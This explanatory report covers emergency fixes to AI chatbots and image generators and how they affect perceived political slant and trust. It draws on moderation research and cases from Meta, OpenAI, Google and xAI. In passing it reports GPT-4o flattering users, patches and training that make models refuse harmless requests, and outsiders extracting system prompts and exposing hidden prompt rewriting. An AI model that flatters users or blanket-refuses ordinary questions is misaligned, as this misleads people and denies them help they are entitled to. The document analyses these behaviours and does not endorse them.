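# Emergency fixes to AI chatbots and image generators: effects on perceived political slant and trust

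## What an emergency patch is, and what counts as political slant

Developers of AI chatbots and image generators can change a system while millions of people are using it, and often do so within hours or days of a public failure. When the failure involves politics, the fix can look political too. In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, Meta programmed its chatbot to decline questions about the shooting, on the grounds that chatbots handle breaking news badly. Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that some social media users accused the tool of hiding information. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Meta's head of global policy, Kaplan (2024), denied any bias but added that "we understand why it could leave people with that impression".

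There is only indirect evidence on whether people generally see emergency fixes as taking a political side and how that affects their trust, because no known experiment has measured opinion before and after a real fix. Interpreting this evidence depends heavily on distinguishing a few terms.

An emergency patch is a change that a developer makes to a deployed model's behaviour within hours or days of a public failure, before full testing. The patch is an overcorrection if it causes errors in the opposite direction or on harmless requests. For example, the block Meta added to stop false answers about the shooting also stopped true ones.

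Perceived slant is the political lean that people see in a model's output. Measured slant is the lean found by a fixed test, such as scoring the model's answers to a set list of policy questions. Trust is willingness to rely on a system's answers, which researchers usually measure with survey questions. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that the developer has the right to make a decision and made it fairly, even if they dislike the result. Someone may trust a chatbot's answers about taxes but deny that its developer has the right to decide what it says about an election.

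### The means of patching

The quickest tool is usually the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before each user's message. The developer can rewrite a few lines of it without changing the trained model, and the new lines apply to new conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such edit. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had begun to flatter users and to feed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night. Such an edit can affect answers on any topic, because the model receives the same lines before a question about cooking and a question about abortion. Users see only that the answers differ. An OpenAI employee mentioned the fix in public, but outsiders could compare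 the old wording with the new because someone had extracted both prompts from the model, as Willison (2025) recounted.

On the Monday, OpenAI began a rollback, which returns a deployed system to an earlier version. It took about 24 hours. A developer can roll back an update without drafting new wording or working out what went wrong, but this undoes the whole update, including the good parts. The April release had also changed the use of memory and fresher data, and the rollback removed these changes along with the flattery. Unless the developer announces the rollback, a user may notice only that the chatbot is behaving as it did before.

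In prompt rewriting, software alters or adds to a user's request before the model receives it. For example, a user types "a nurse at work" and the software passes on "a nurse at work, any age or ethnicity". Google's Gemini image generator drew wide attention to the technique in 2024. A developer can change a rewriting rule about as quickly as a system prompt, and the change affects every request that fits the rule. Users see only their own request and the resulting picture, so they cannot tell whether a detail came from an added phrase or from the model itself.

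Filters and blocked topics use software separate from the model. This software compares the request or the reply with a list of words, or passes it to a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories). If there is a match, it substitutes a stock refusal, a reply that declines to answer or carry out the request. A word list can go live very quickly. A good classifier takes longer, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, note that it is hard to score political bias with existing classifiers and to set a threshold for refusing. Users can notice this fix more easily than any other, though the stock message rarely gives the reason for the refusal.

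A developer can also withdraw a feature, as Google did when it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. This is quick and visible, but it also takes the feature away from everyone who used it harmlessly. It may also come too late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a run of odd goblin metaphors to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but by then training had spread the habit to responses given without it. The next model, GPT-5.5, never offered the personality but still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

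Retraining changes the model itself. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then has it write many replies and rewards the better ones. This is the slowest repair. GPT-4o, for example, received five major updates in roughly its first year. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so the company put an instruction against them into Codex, its coding tool, as a stopgap. A retrained model may appear to users under a new version name or the old one.

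Retraining can be the least precise way to repair a model's political answers, because it can also change answers on other political topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, written in dry academic prose that named no party or politician. Right-leaning answers moved the model rightward on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and left-leaning answers moved it leftward. Putting five of the same examples into the system prompt instead shifted the model in the same direction, but by a fraction of the amount. Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, located units inside models that govern stance across several political topics at once. Their method reduced the spillover between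 topics by 20% on average. Neither team studied a developer's own repair, with the extra data and checks that a large company would bring. Still, a company that retrains a model to settle one political complaint has reason to test its answers on every other political subject.

Developers make many of these changes without telling the public. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users get. It examined nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one its safety documents describe.

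### Why a quick fix spreads

A developer usually learns of a public failure through a single bad exchange. The topic, the framing of the request, the tone of the reply and perhaps a false claim combined to make it bad. A short rule cannot describe the whole combination, so the developer bases the rule on something easy to name, such as the topic or a word in the request. The rule then applies to every request with that feature, and most of those are ordinary because ordinary requests far outnumber offending ones. A capable model can follow a longer instruction with exceptions, but somebody has to foresee those exceptions in a hurry, without the testing that would reveal the ones they missed.

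Suppose a chatbot writes a cruel joke about immigrants, the joke spreads online, and the developer blocks the topic of immigration that evening. The next day, users send 10,000 requests about immigration. Of these, 20 are for similar jokes, and the rest are for help with a visa form, a school essay or a summary of a court ruling. The chatbot refuses them all, so 9,980 of the refusals, or 99.8%, are of harmless requests.

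The developer now narrows the rule to the phrase "illegal immigrants", which appeared in the original request. Say that half the questions come from conservatives, who use the phrase in 15% of them, and half from liberals, who use it in 5%. The new rule refuses 750 questions from conservatives and 250 from liberals. If 15 of those 1,000 were requests for cruel jokes, harmless refusals have dropped from 9,980 to 985, or by about 90%. But conservatives are now refused three times as often as liberals, whereas the broad block treated both groups alike. This happens even though the rule mentions no party and the developer may have chosen it without thinking about politics.

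Training can produce the same effect without any written rule. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests and added an explicit refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a chosen keyword. The models then complied less often with harmless questions containing that keyword, while their compliance with other questions hardly changed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how the innocent wording around a harmful request can itself become a cue for refusal. In the models' internal representations, the harmless questions they rejected were closer to such wording than the ones they accepted. A standard example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists several test sets on which models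 refuse safe requests because they contain alarming words.

Meta had a second mishap in the weeks after the Trump shooting, this time with image-matching software. Fact-checkers had correctly labelled a doctored photograph in which the Secret Service agents around Trump appeared to smile. The software applies the same label to near-copies of labelled images. According to Kaplan, it marked the genuine photograph as altered too, because the two differed only subtly.

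### Neutrality has no single test

Judging whether a patch introduced a slant requires some idea of what an unslanted answer would be. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible in principle. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Looking at consequences or intentions doesn't settle the matter either, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another's intentions. Fisher and colleagues propose eight partial substitutes, from refusing to answer to presenting all reasonable views, and each gives up something that another keeps.

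Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a testable standard called maximum equal approval. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), he defines a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their view, with the same share approving on both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) are the approval the answer receives from each side. An answer is ruled out if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

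Without the first step, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral. The team asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, on a scale from 0 to 1. The default answers of xAI's Grok scored nearly the same on both sides, 0.60 on the conservative side and 0.61 on the liberal side. But they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph scored 0.68 and 0.69, and were the most neutral available on 60% of issues. GPT's default answers scored 0.60 on the conservative side and 0.72 on the liberal side.

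Accuracy is a different standard because, as Stray points out, someone can mislead with only true facts by choosing which to mention, and a question such as whether to tax carbon depends partly on values. Conversely, people can approve of answers that are false. Stray and colleagues grant this, but expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards the facts. They leave this to be tested, and it looks like the weakest part of the proposal when one side firmly believes something false. Some people also object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the balanced answer replaced one that argued their own view.

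A refusal takes no side in its wording, so it passes a test that looks for partisan content, but it does worse by this measure because it gives neither side anything to approve of. Fisher and colleagues say refusal helps with safety and fairness but is less useful and limits the user's freedom to get information. They add that a model that refuses on one side only is biased as a system, even if each refusal is bland. The hypothetical keyword rule above has this bias. The Berkeley survey doesn't show how much approval a blanket refusal would get, because its planned types of answer did not include one.

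### Change, notice and motive

Arguments about a patch tend to run together three questions: did the output change, did people notice, and did they see a political motive?

Model answers vary from one run to the next, so two screenshots cannot show whether the output changed. The same questions have to be asked repeatedly before and after the patch. In the daily tests in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before the release of its successor. The choice of test also matters. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after an edit to its stored knowledge. A yes-or-no questionnaire showed almost no difference, but in free text the edited model digressed into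 the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union.

A real change may also pass with little notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, it was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. After eight weeks, these users rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than users of the unmodified version did. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but their trust showed no detectable difference. An emergency patch normally follows a public failure and attracts news coverage, while this hidden attempt to persuade involved neither.

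Motive is the hardest to establish from outside, but users form a view of it anyway. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's behaviour on abortion questions changed between a release tested in February 2026 and one tested in July, and stated that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended the change. When the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website on 29 September 2026, it contradicted President Trump by answering that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the next morning the chatbot told Lotz it did not provide "political commentary", while some of Lotz's colleagues elsewhere still got the answer. Lotz was getting it again by the time the article appeared. A former federal technology official suggested chance variation on a borderline question, differences between the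 two models that power the site, or stored replies that the site reuses for up to two hours. Another expert, Rumman Chowdhury, said that chance was possible but that the site's restrictions could also be bending answers towards what the president wants. Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had patched the chatbot, but *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that people were already speculating about interference by the administration.

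## Studies of social media moderation: why a neutral rule can look partisan

Social media companies faced suspicions of political bias years before chatbot companies did. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) remove posts and suspend accounts under rules that name no party, but American conservatives in particular have accused them of enforcing those rules against one side. Researchers have been testing that accusation since the late 2010s. Their studies did not test changes to chatbots, so they apply to emergency patches only by analogy. But several of them measure moderators' actions separately from users' beliefs about those actions, which is rare in research on chatbots.

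A neutral rule might look partisan for three main reasons, which can all be true at once but lead to different predictions. The first is the hostile media effect, the tendency of opposed partisans each to see the same coverage as biased against them. If this explains the complaints, both sides should object to the same decision, and the most committed people should object most, whatever the moderators do. The second is that one group may break the rules more often. Moderators will then sanction that group more, but the gap should shrink or vanish when researchers compare people who behaved alike. The third is that the two sides may want different things removed. They should then disagree about a removal even when they agree that the post is false, and even when the post attacks their own party.

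### The hostile media effect

The hostile media effect takes its name from research on television news. In an experiment published in 1985, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same American network reports on the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side and the journalists were hostile. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* (2026) recounts the experiment and cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies, which found a moderate effect that was larger among people more involved in the issue.

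Researchers commonly suggest three mechanisms. Partisans may classify neutral statements as hostile. They may remember the hostile parts of a report better than the friendly parts. Or they may apply a different standard of fairness, since someone who is sure their side is right will think an even-handed report gives the other side too much room. The early work is a poor guide to people with mild views because it concentrated on strong partisans, as *Public thoughts on incentivizing COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the United States* points out.

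The publisher's identity also affects whether people see coverage as biased. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments, with 817 and 819 participants, on coverage of police conduct and COVID-19 norms. Partisans saw neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side of politics, even after controlling for their prior beliefs about the outlet and the content. Yet this had little effect on their willingness to share the story. Similarly, in the hidden-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, a small increase in perceived bias came with no detectable loss of trust. A study that measures only whether people perceive bias can therefore mislead about how they respond to it, and vice versa.

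Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, had 102 people evaluate a newspaper article. They saw less bias when they rated specific features with the text in front of them than when they judged the whole article without looking back at it. Those who had already considered the article's overall bias rated its details more harshly. This is discouraging for companies that moderate posts, because most people hear about a removal from someone who is angry about it and can't check the removed post.

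The hostile media effect predicts complaints from both sides. In the United States, however, mainly conservatives have accused platforms of biased moderation. The effect can't easily explain this imbalance unless conservatives are also more involved in the issue. A difference in how often moderators sanction each side would explain it better.

### Unequal rates of rule-breaking

Suppose a platform has two groups of 1,000 users each, and 4% of group A and 10% of group B break a rule. The platform's software catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It has no information about which group a user belongs to.

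| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who break the rule | 40 | 100 |
| Violators caught | 32 | 80 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 9.6 | 9 |
| Total sanctioned | about 42 | 89 |

The platform sanctions more than twice as many people in group B, although the rule ignores politics. In general, group B's sanction rate exceeds group A's by (*p*_B − *p*_A)(*h* − *f*), where *p*_A and *p*_B are the shares of each group that break the rule, *h* is the share of violators caught and *f* is the share of other users wrongly flagged. Here the difference is 0.06 × 0.79, or about 47 people per thousand. It disappears only if both groups break the rule at the same rate, or if the software is useless because it flags innocent users as often as violators.

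Each group also includes nine or ten people whom the platform sanctioned by mistake. These mistakes make up 23% of the sanctions in group A and only 10% of those in group B. But group B has about as many wrongly sanctioned members as group A and many more sanctions overall, so its members could reasonably suspect a campaign against them.

They could also be right, and the totals alone cannot show whether they are. If both groups broke the rule at the same 4% rate, software that flagged about 6% of group B's innocent members would also produce 89 sanctions.

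This is why the definition of bias matters. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, set out two definitions from research on fairness in machine learning. Let *M* stand for moderation, *P* for political leaning and *J* for whatever can justify moderation, such as hate speech. Independence requires equal rates overall:

P(*M* | *P* = left) = P(*M* | *P* = right)

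Separation requires equal rates among cases that are alike in the relevant respects:

P(*M* | *P* = left, *J*) = P(*M* | *P* = right, *J*)

The invented platform's sanction rates for the two groups are 4.2% and 8.9%, so it fails the test of independence, but it passes the test of separation because it treats violators the same in both groups, and likewise non-violators. Much of the public argument about moderation is between people who count sanctions, and so assume that independence is the right test, and companies that defend themselves by appealing to separation.

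*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a *Nature* study by Mosleh and four colleagues of Twitter suspensions after the 2020 US presidential election. The team identified 100,000 accounts that had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of which had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. But the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

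The two ratios are very close, though this doesn't prove that Twitter suspended people for sharing such links. The researchers don't rule out bias by Twitter, but argue that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias in either direction when behaviour is also unequal. The sample consisted of politically active users at an unusual moment, but the researchers found a similar link between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

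Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) came closer to testing separation directly in *Bias Misperceived*, a study of YouTube. They recorded 84,068 comments on 258 political videos in January 2018 and counted those that had disappeared by June as moderated. By then, 4.20% of comments under right-leaning videos had disappeared, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones, which looks like strong support for the conservative complaint.

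However, the comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, and the videos themselves attracted more dislikes and more often contained claims that fact-checkers had rated false. The researchers therefore used features such as these to estimate each comment's propensity score, the likelihood that it belonged to a right-leaning video, and compared comments with similar scores from the two sides. Among these matched comments, 2.52% disappeared on the right and 2.51% on the left. Even after matching, comments were more likely to disappear from false videos than from true ones (3.32% against 1.17%), and from politically extreme channels than from moderate ones (3.57% against 2.36%). The dataset contained more extreme channels on the right than on the left, which may partly explain why conservatives saw bias.

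The study's researchers could not tell whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They also classified the politics of the video, not the commenter, and liberals can comment on conservative videos. The result is good evidence against a large bias in how YouTube treated similar comments, but weaker evidence about how it treated conservatives.

### When the complaint is partly right

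Ravelry, a social network for people who knit, crochet or spin yarn, hosts a busy political forum called Big Issues Debate. Liberals outnumber conservatives there, and conservatives have long complained about the moderators. Shen, Yoder and colleagues checked the complaints against nearly ten years of moderators' decisions, in 350,376 posts by 3,320 users (*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, 2018).

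Moderators on the forum review a post after a member flags it. If it breaks one of six rules, such as "Behave civilly", they cross out the offending words and give a reason. Most users who had been moderated accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that others had written similar things without being moderated. One conservative complained of being "outnumbered 50 to 1". A liberal doubted that the moderators were unfair to conservatives but acknowledged that a liberal would be expected to think so.

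Shen and colleagues used a statistical model to sort sentences by what the writer was doing, such as stating a fact or making a joke. Three kinds of sentence were especially common in moderated posts: personal opinions (including harsh judgements of other users), short exclamations, and dismissive questions about someone else's view. The team then compared posts with similar amounts of this behaviour. The odds that moderators would strike a post were 5.7 times as high if its author usually held minority views. A history of recent moderation also raised the odds, but by much less.

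Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the bias small and say that users often exaggerate it. They rely on a standardised effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.13. Cohen's *d* will be low when moderators strike very few posts from anyone. If they struck 2 of every 1,000 posts by majority-view users, for example, odds 5.7 times as high would mean striking about 11 of every 1,000 posts by minority-view users. Nearly all of a conservative's posts would survive, but moderators would still strike them more than five times as often as a liberal's. Conservatives who said that the forum treated them unequally were therefore right about the direction of the bias, even if they overstated its effect on them.

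The moderators could have produced this result without being partisan. They reviewed only the posts that members flagged, and because most members were liberal, more people had a motive to flag a conservative's post than a liberal's. Even if the moderators had judged every flagged post fairly, they would have missed more of the majority's offences. Vague rules also leave room for unconscious bias in moderators and for users to think their own posts were civil.

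The studies that found no bias have a different problem because they depend on someone's judgment about which posts are alike. The YouTube study relied on ratings from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, which some conservatives consider biased. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adjusting the ratings. The result stayed the same if they assumed the fact-checkers were slightly biased against conservatives, but if they assumed a high degree of bias, they found that YouTube's moderation was also biased against the right. The result also changed, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, when they moved the cutoff for classifying a channel as left or right.

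Mosleh's team tried to avoid the problem by having politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the news sites, alongside eight professional fact-checkers. Both sets of ratings led to the same conclusion. MIT Sloan, the business school of Mosleh's co-author David Rand, reports that the conclusion held even when the raters were all Republicans.

More recent work does not rely on fact-checkers. X lets users propose explanatory notes, called Community Notes, for posts they consider misleading. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, a test much like Stray's standard of approval from both sides. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed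 note. They had written 70% of the posts whose notes passed the test, 2.3 times as many as Democrats, even though a separate sample suggested that Democrats posted more on X overall.

If Democrats had simply been flagging their opponents, the requirement for agreement should have reduced the imbalance, but the imbalance grew. This is the best available evidence against the claim that liberal fact-checkers created the gap. The finding still depends on which posts users chose to write notes about, and the researchers inferred each author's party, mainly from the accounts that person followed.

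Whoever the raters are, the test of separation relies on the assumption that the rule itself is justified. Someone who controls for swearing, for instance, has already accepted that swearing justifies removal. The hypothetical chatbot that refused every question containing "illegal immigrants" would pass the test if that phrase counted as a justification, even though the choice of phrase created the slant. A company can use statistics to show that it applied a rule evenly, but it needs a separate argument to show that the rule was fair.

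### Disagreement about removal itself

People who agree on the facts and see no bias in how moderators apply a rule may still reject the rule. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) designed a survey experiment to separate disagreement about what is true from disagreement about what a company should remove. In the summer of 2021, they showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one that suited the respondent's own party and one that suited the opposing party. They told respondents that fact-checkers had established that both headlines were false.

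Democrats said that the company should remove the headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Democrats called removal censorship 29% of the time, and Republicans 65%. Despite the warning, respondents still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But when Appel and colleagues counted only people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The gap also persisted for eight headlines that both parties, on average, considered false.

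The experiment also tested whether people protect their own side. Republicans were equally reluctant to remove a headline whichever party it helped. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats. This 11-point difference is evidence of party loyalty, but it is much smaller than the 41-point gap between Democrats and Republicans when each judged headlines that helped the other party. Most of the conflict in this experiment therefore came from different views about removal in general.

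An earlier survey found the same thing on other subjects. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 people whether they would remove posts about election denial, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change. Partisans differed even among respondents who knew the relevant facts. Appel and colleagues note a 30% partisan difference over removing Holocaust denial, the one topic where Democrats and Republicans held similar beliefs about the facts.

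Neither survey can show how permanent the disagreement is. Republicans may be more committed to free expression, or they may be following party leaders who have called moderation censorship for years. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech, which suggests that the positions can change. Their headlines also all attacked politicians, so other content might divide people differently. Unequal rates affected even the choice of headlines. Appel and colleagues took them from Snopes, where recent false claims that suited Democrats were so much scarcer that the researchers had to go further back to find enough.

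More recent research has looked at milder measures than removal. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) surveyed 1,010 Americans who used social media at least weekly. Respondents rated ten measures against misinformation after being randomly told that either the government or the platforms would carry them out. Their support depended on how fair and intrusive they thought a measure was, as well as how effective. A company that defends a measure only as effective therefore leaves objections about fairness and intrusiveness unanswered.

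### A sudden change of policy on Reddit

The closest parallel to an emergency patch is a policy change on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums called subreddits. On 27 September 2018 Reddit announced that it was expanding its use of quarantine, which hides a subreddit from searches and recommendations and stops it from earning advertising revenue. It quarantined more than 20 subreddits at once and introduced a way for their moderators to appeal. Shen and Rosé (2019), in *The Discourse of Online Content Moderation*, collected the 9,836 comments that 3,640 users posted under the announcement over the next month. They inferred each commenter's political leaning from the subreddits where they had been active in the month before.

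Both sides criticised the decision, but for different reasons. Right-leaning commenters wrote of "silencing" and an "echo chamber", and appealed to the ideal of an open internet. Left-leaning commenters more often accused Reddit of "picking and choosing", and argued that it had done too little and that some of the quarantined subreddits deserved a ban. They also defended a private company's right to hide content. Many comments objected that Reddit had left The_Donald, a large pro-Trump subreddit, alone.

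Opposed groups both complained about this decision, which resembles the hostile media effect, but their complaints were compatible. A company can suppress some political speech and also apply its rules inconsistently. Most of the newly quarantined subreddits were associated with the right, so right-leaning users had more to lose, and their complaint need not reflect a misperception. Shen and Rosé also warn against reducing the dispute to conservatives who love free speech and liberals who don't. People on both sides condemned hate speech and censorship, and accused their opponents of encouraging violence.

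The appeals process took up most of the announcement, yet only 0.13% of the comments mentioned it. This may be relevant to developers who patch chatbots, since they also tend to surround a controversial change with promises about better procedures. The study shows which objections the sudden change provoked, but it did not measure opinion before the announcement, so it cannot show whether the change altered anyone's view of Reddit. People who comment on a policy change are also likely to feel more strongly about it than those who don't.

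### Who decides and what they decide

If users distrust a company's own moderators, the company might hand decisions to someone else. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied how legitimate different decision-makers seemed to 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four real posts on divisive subjects, each with a decision to take it down or leave it up. The researchers chose the decisions at random and attributed them to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Participants answered five questions about legitimacy, including whether the decision-maker could be impartial and whether it should have the authority to decide, which were combined into a score with a range of 20 points. They learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

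The expert panel scored highest, 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury. The contractors' score did not differ reliably from any of the others. The jury's low score surprised the researchers, who had expected its democratic character to help. Many participants feared that ordinary users would vote for their own opinions.

Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more to its perceived legitimacy than who had made it. Those who agreed most rated decisions about 7.4 points more legitimate than those who disagreed most, a gap four times the advantage of experts over algorithms. Leaving a post up also counted as a decision, so someone who wanted it removed was disagreeing too. There was no sign that a better-regarded process softened the reaction to an unwelcome outcome. The sample was small, and the study deliberately used posts that divided people, which gave agreement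 more room to affect the ratings. The process might matter relatively more for less divisive posts.

People can believe that an algorithm is impartial and still not trust it, which is especially relevant to AI developers. Just over half of the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, usually because it had no beliefs or agenda of its own, but only 30% named it as the most trustworthy and 34% named it as the least. Some doubted that software could understand context, and 16% worried that the company could build its own bias into the program.

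### What carries over to chatbots

The arithmetic of unequal rates also applies to refusals such as those in the "illegal immigrants" example, so a count of refusals by party cannot show whether the developer intended the difference. AI developers probably also face the flagging problem seen on Ravelry, because they learn of many failures from public complaints. The side that complains more, or has more prominent people complaining for it, may get more of its problems fixed. A series of patches could then lean in one direction even if each was a reasonable response to a real fault.

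Researchers can in some ways test a chatbot for even-handedness more easily than they can test social media moderation. The YouTube team had to search for comments that happened to be alike, and could never be sure that it had controlled for everything. A chatbot auditor can test even-handedness directly by writing matching requests from the left and the right and sending both, although the auditor still has to decide what counts as a match.

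Social media moderation and chatbot patches differ most in whose speech the company alters. A platform removes a user's post and may suspend the user, while a chatbot patch changes the company's own output for everyone, and nobody loses a post or an account. A platform can sometimes defend unequal sanctions by showing that one group broke the rules more, but that defence is of little use to a chatbot developer whose own model wrote the offensive answer. In this respect the developer resembles a broadcaster more than a moderator, which makes the original research on television news a better guide than it first appears. However, the viewers in the 1985 experiment all watched the same reports, whereas chatbots give different people different answers, so two partisans who each complain of bias may be describing different texts.

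It is also unclear whether the dislike of removal that Appel and colleagues found among Republicans extends to a company correcting its own chatbot, because the researchers asked about other people's posts. Someone who objects when Facebook deletes a false headline may not mind when Meta stops its chatbot from writing one. It is less clear that they would accept a refusal, which withholds something they asked for. The users who accused Meta's chatbot of hiding information about the Trump shooting sounded much like the Reddit users who accused the site of silencing people.

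Mistakes caused by a patch are also easier to demonstrate than wrongful sanctions. The invented platform sanctioned nine or ten innocent people in each group, and outsiders had only those people's word that they had done nothing wrong. If a patch makes a chatbot refuse a harmless question, thousands of people can ask the same question, see the refusal and post screenshots.

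## Google's Gemini image generator in 2024

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini posted pictures it had generated of Black Founding Fathers and a female pope, and many conservatives took them as proof of political bias. Google had been trying to correct an older fault in image generators, which tend to fill in any detail a request leaves open with whatever was most common in their training pictures. The Intercept (2023) reported that users of OpenAI's early image generators got only women when they typed "flight attendant" and only men when they typed "builder". When testers asked for "a person", they usually got a white man.

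Safety measures could make this worse. OpenAI filtered explicit material out of its training images, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered set sometimes produced more men and fewer women than models trained on the original set.

### The precedent of DALL-E 2

OpenAI gave a limited group of people access to DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and some of them soon flagged biased images. On 18 July the company announced a fix, which its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes only as a technique that applies when a request mentions a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender.

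Users worked out the method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Asian" and "Africa". If software adds a word to the end of such a prompt, that word becomes the text on the sign. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). OpenAI then confirmed to the magazine that it was adding a race and gender to "underspecified" requests, with weights based on the world's population.

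OpenAI also reported that, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure came from an internal evaluation, and OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure measures only whether people noticed diversity, not whether they approved, thought the pictures accurate or suspected a political motive.

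Most academics who criticised the change in 2022 thought it superficial. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it "a sticking plaster". Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI had corrected the user instead of the model, and that this kind of anti-racism mainly served the company's business. In 2024, conservatives attacked a similar intervention at Google, which they said imposed diversity where it didn't belong.

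### From launch to pause

Google launched Gemini's image feature at the start of February 2024. By 21 February, complaints were spreading on X. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Another user wrote that asking for more historically accurate Founding Fathers had made the pictures less accurate.

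Google first admitted a problem that day, saying that generating a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised further tuning for historical subjects. On Thursday 22 February Google instead paused all generation of images of people. On Friday Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, apologised and explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He promised extensive testing before the feature came back. Google began restoring it in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers.

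### Google's two causes

Raghavan gave two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. Google has users all over the world, and it wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to return people of more than one ethnicity.

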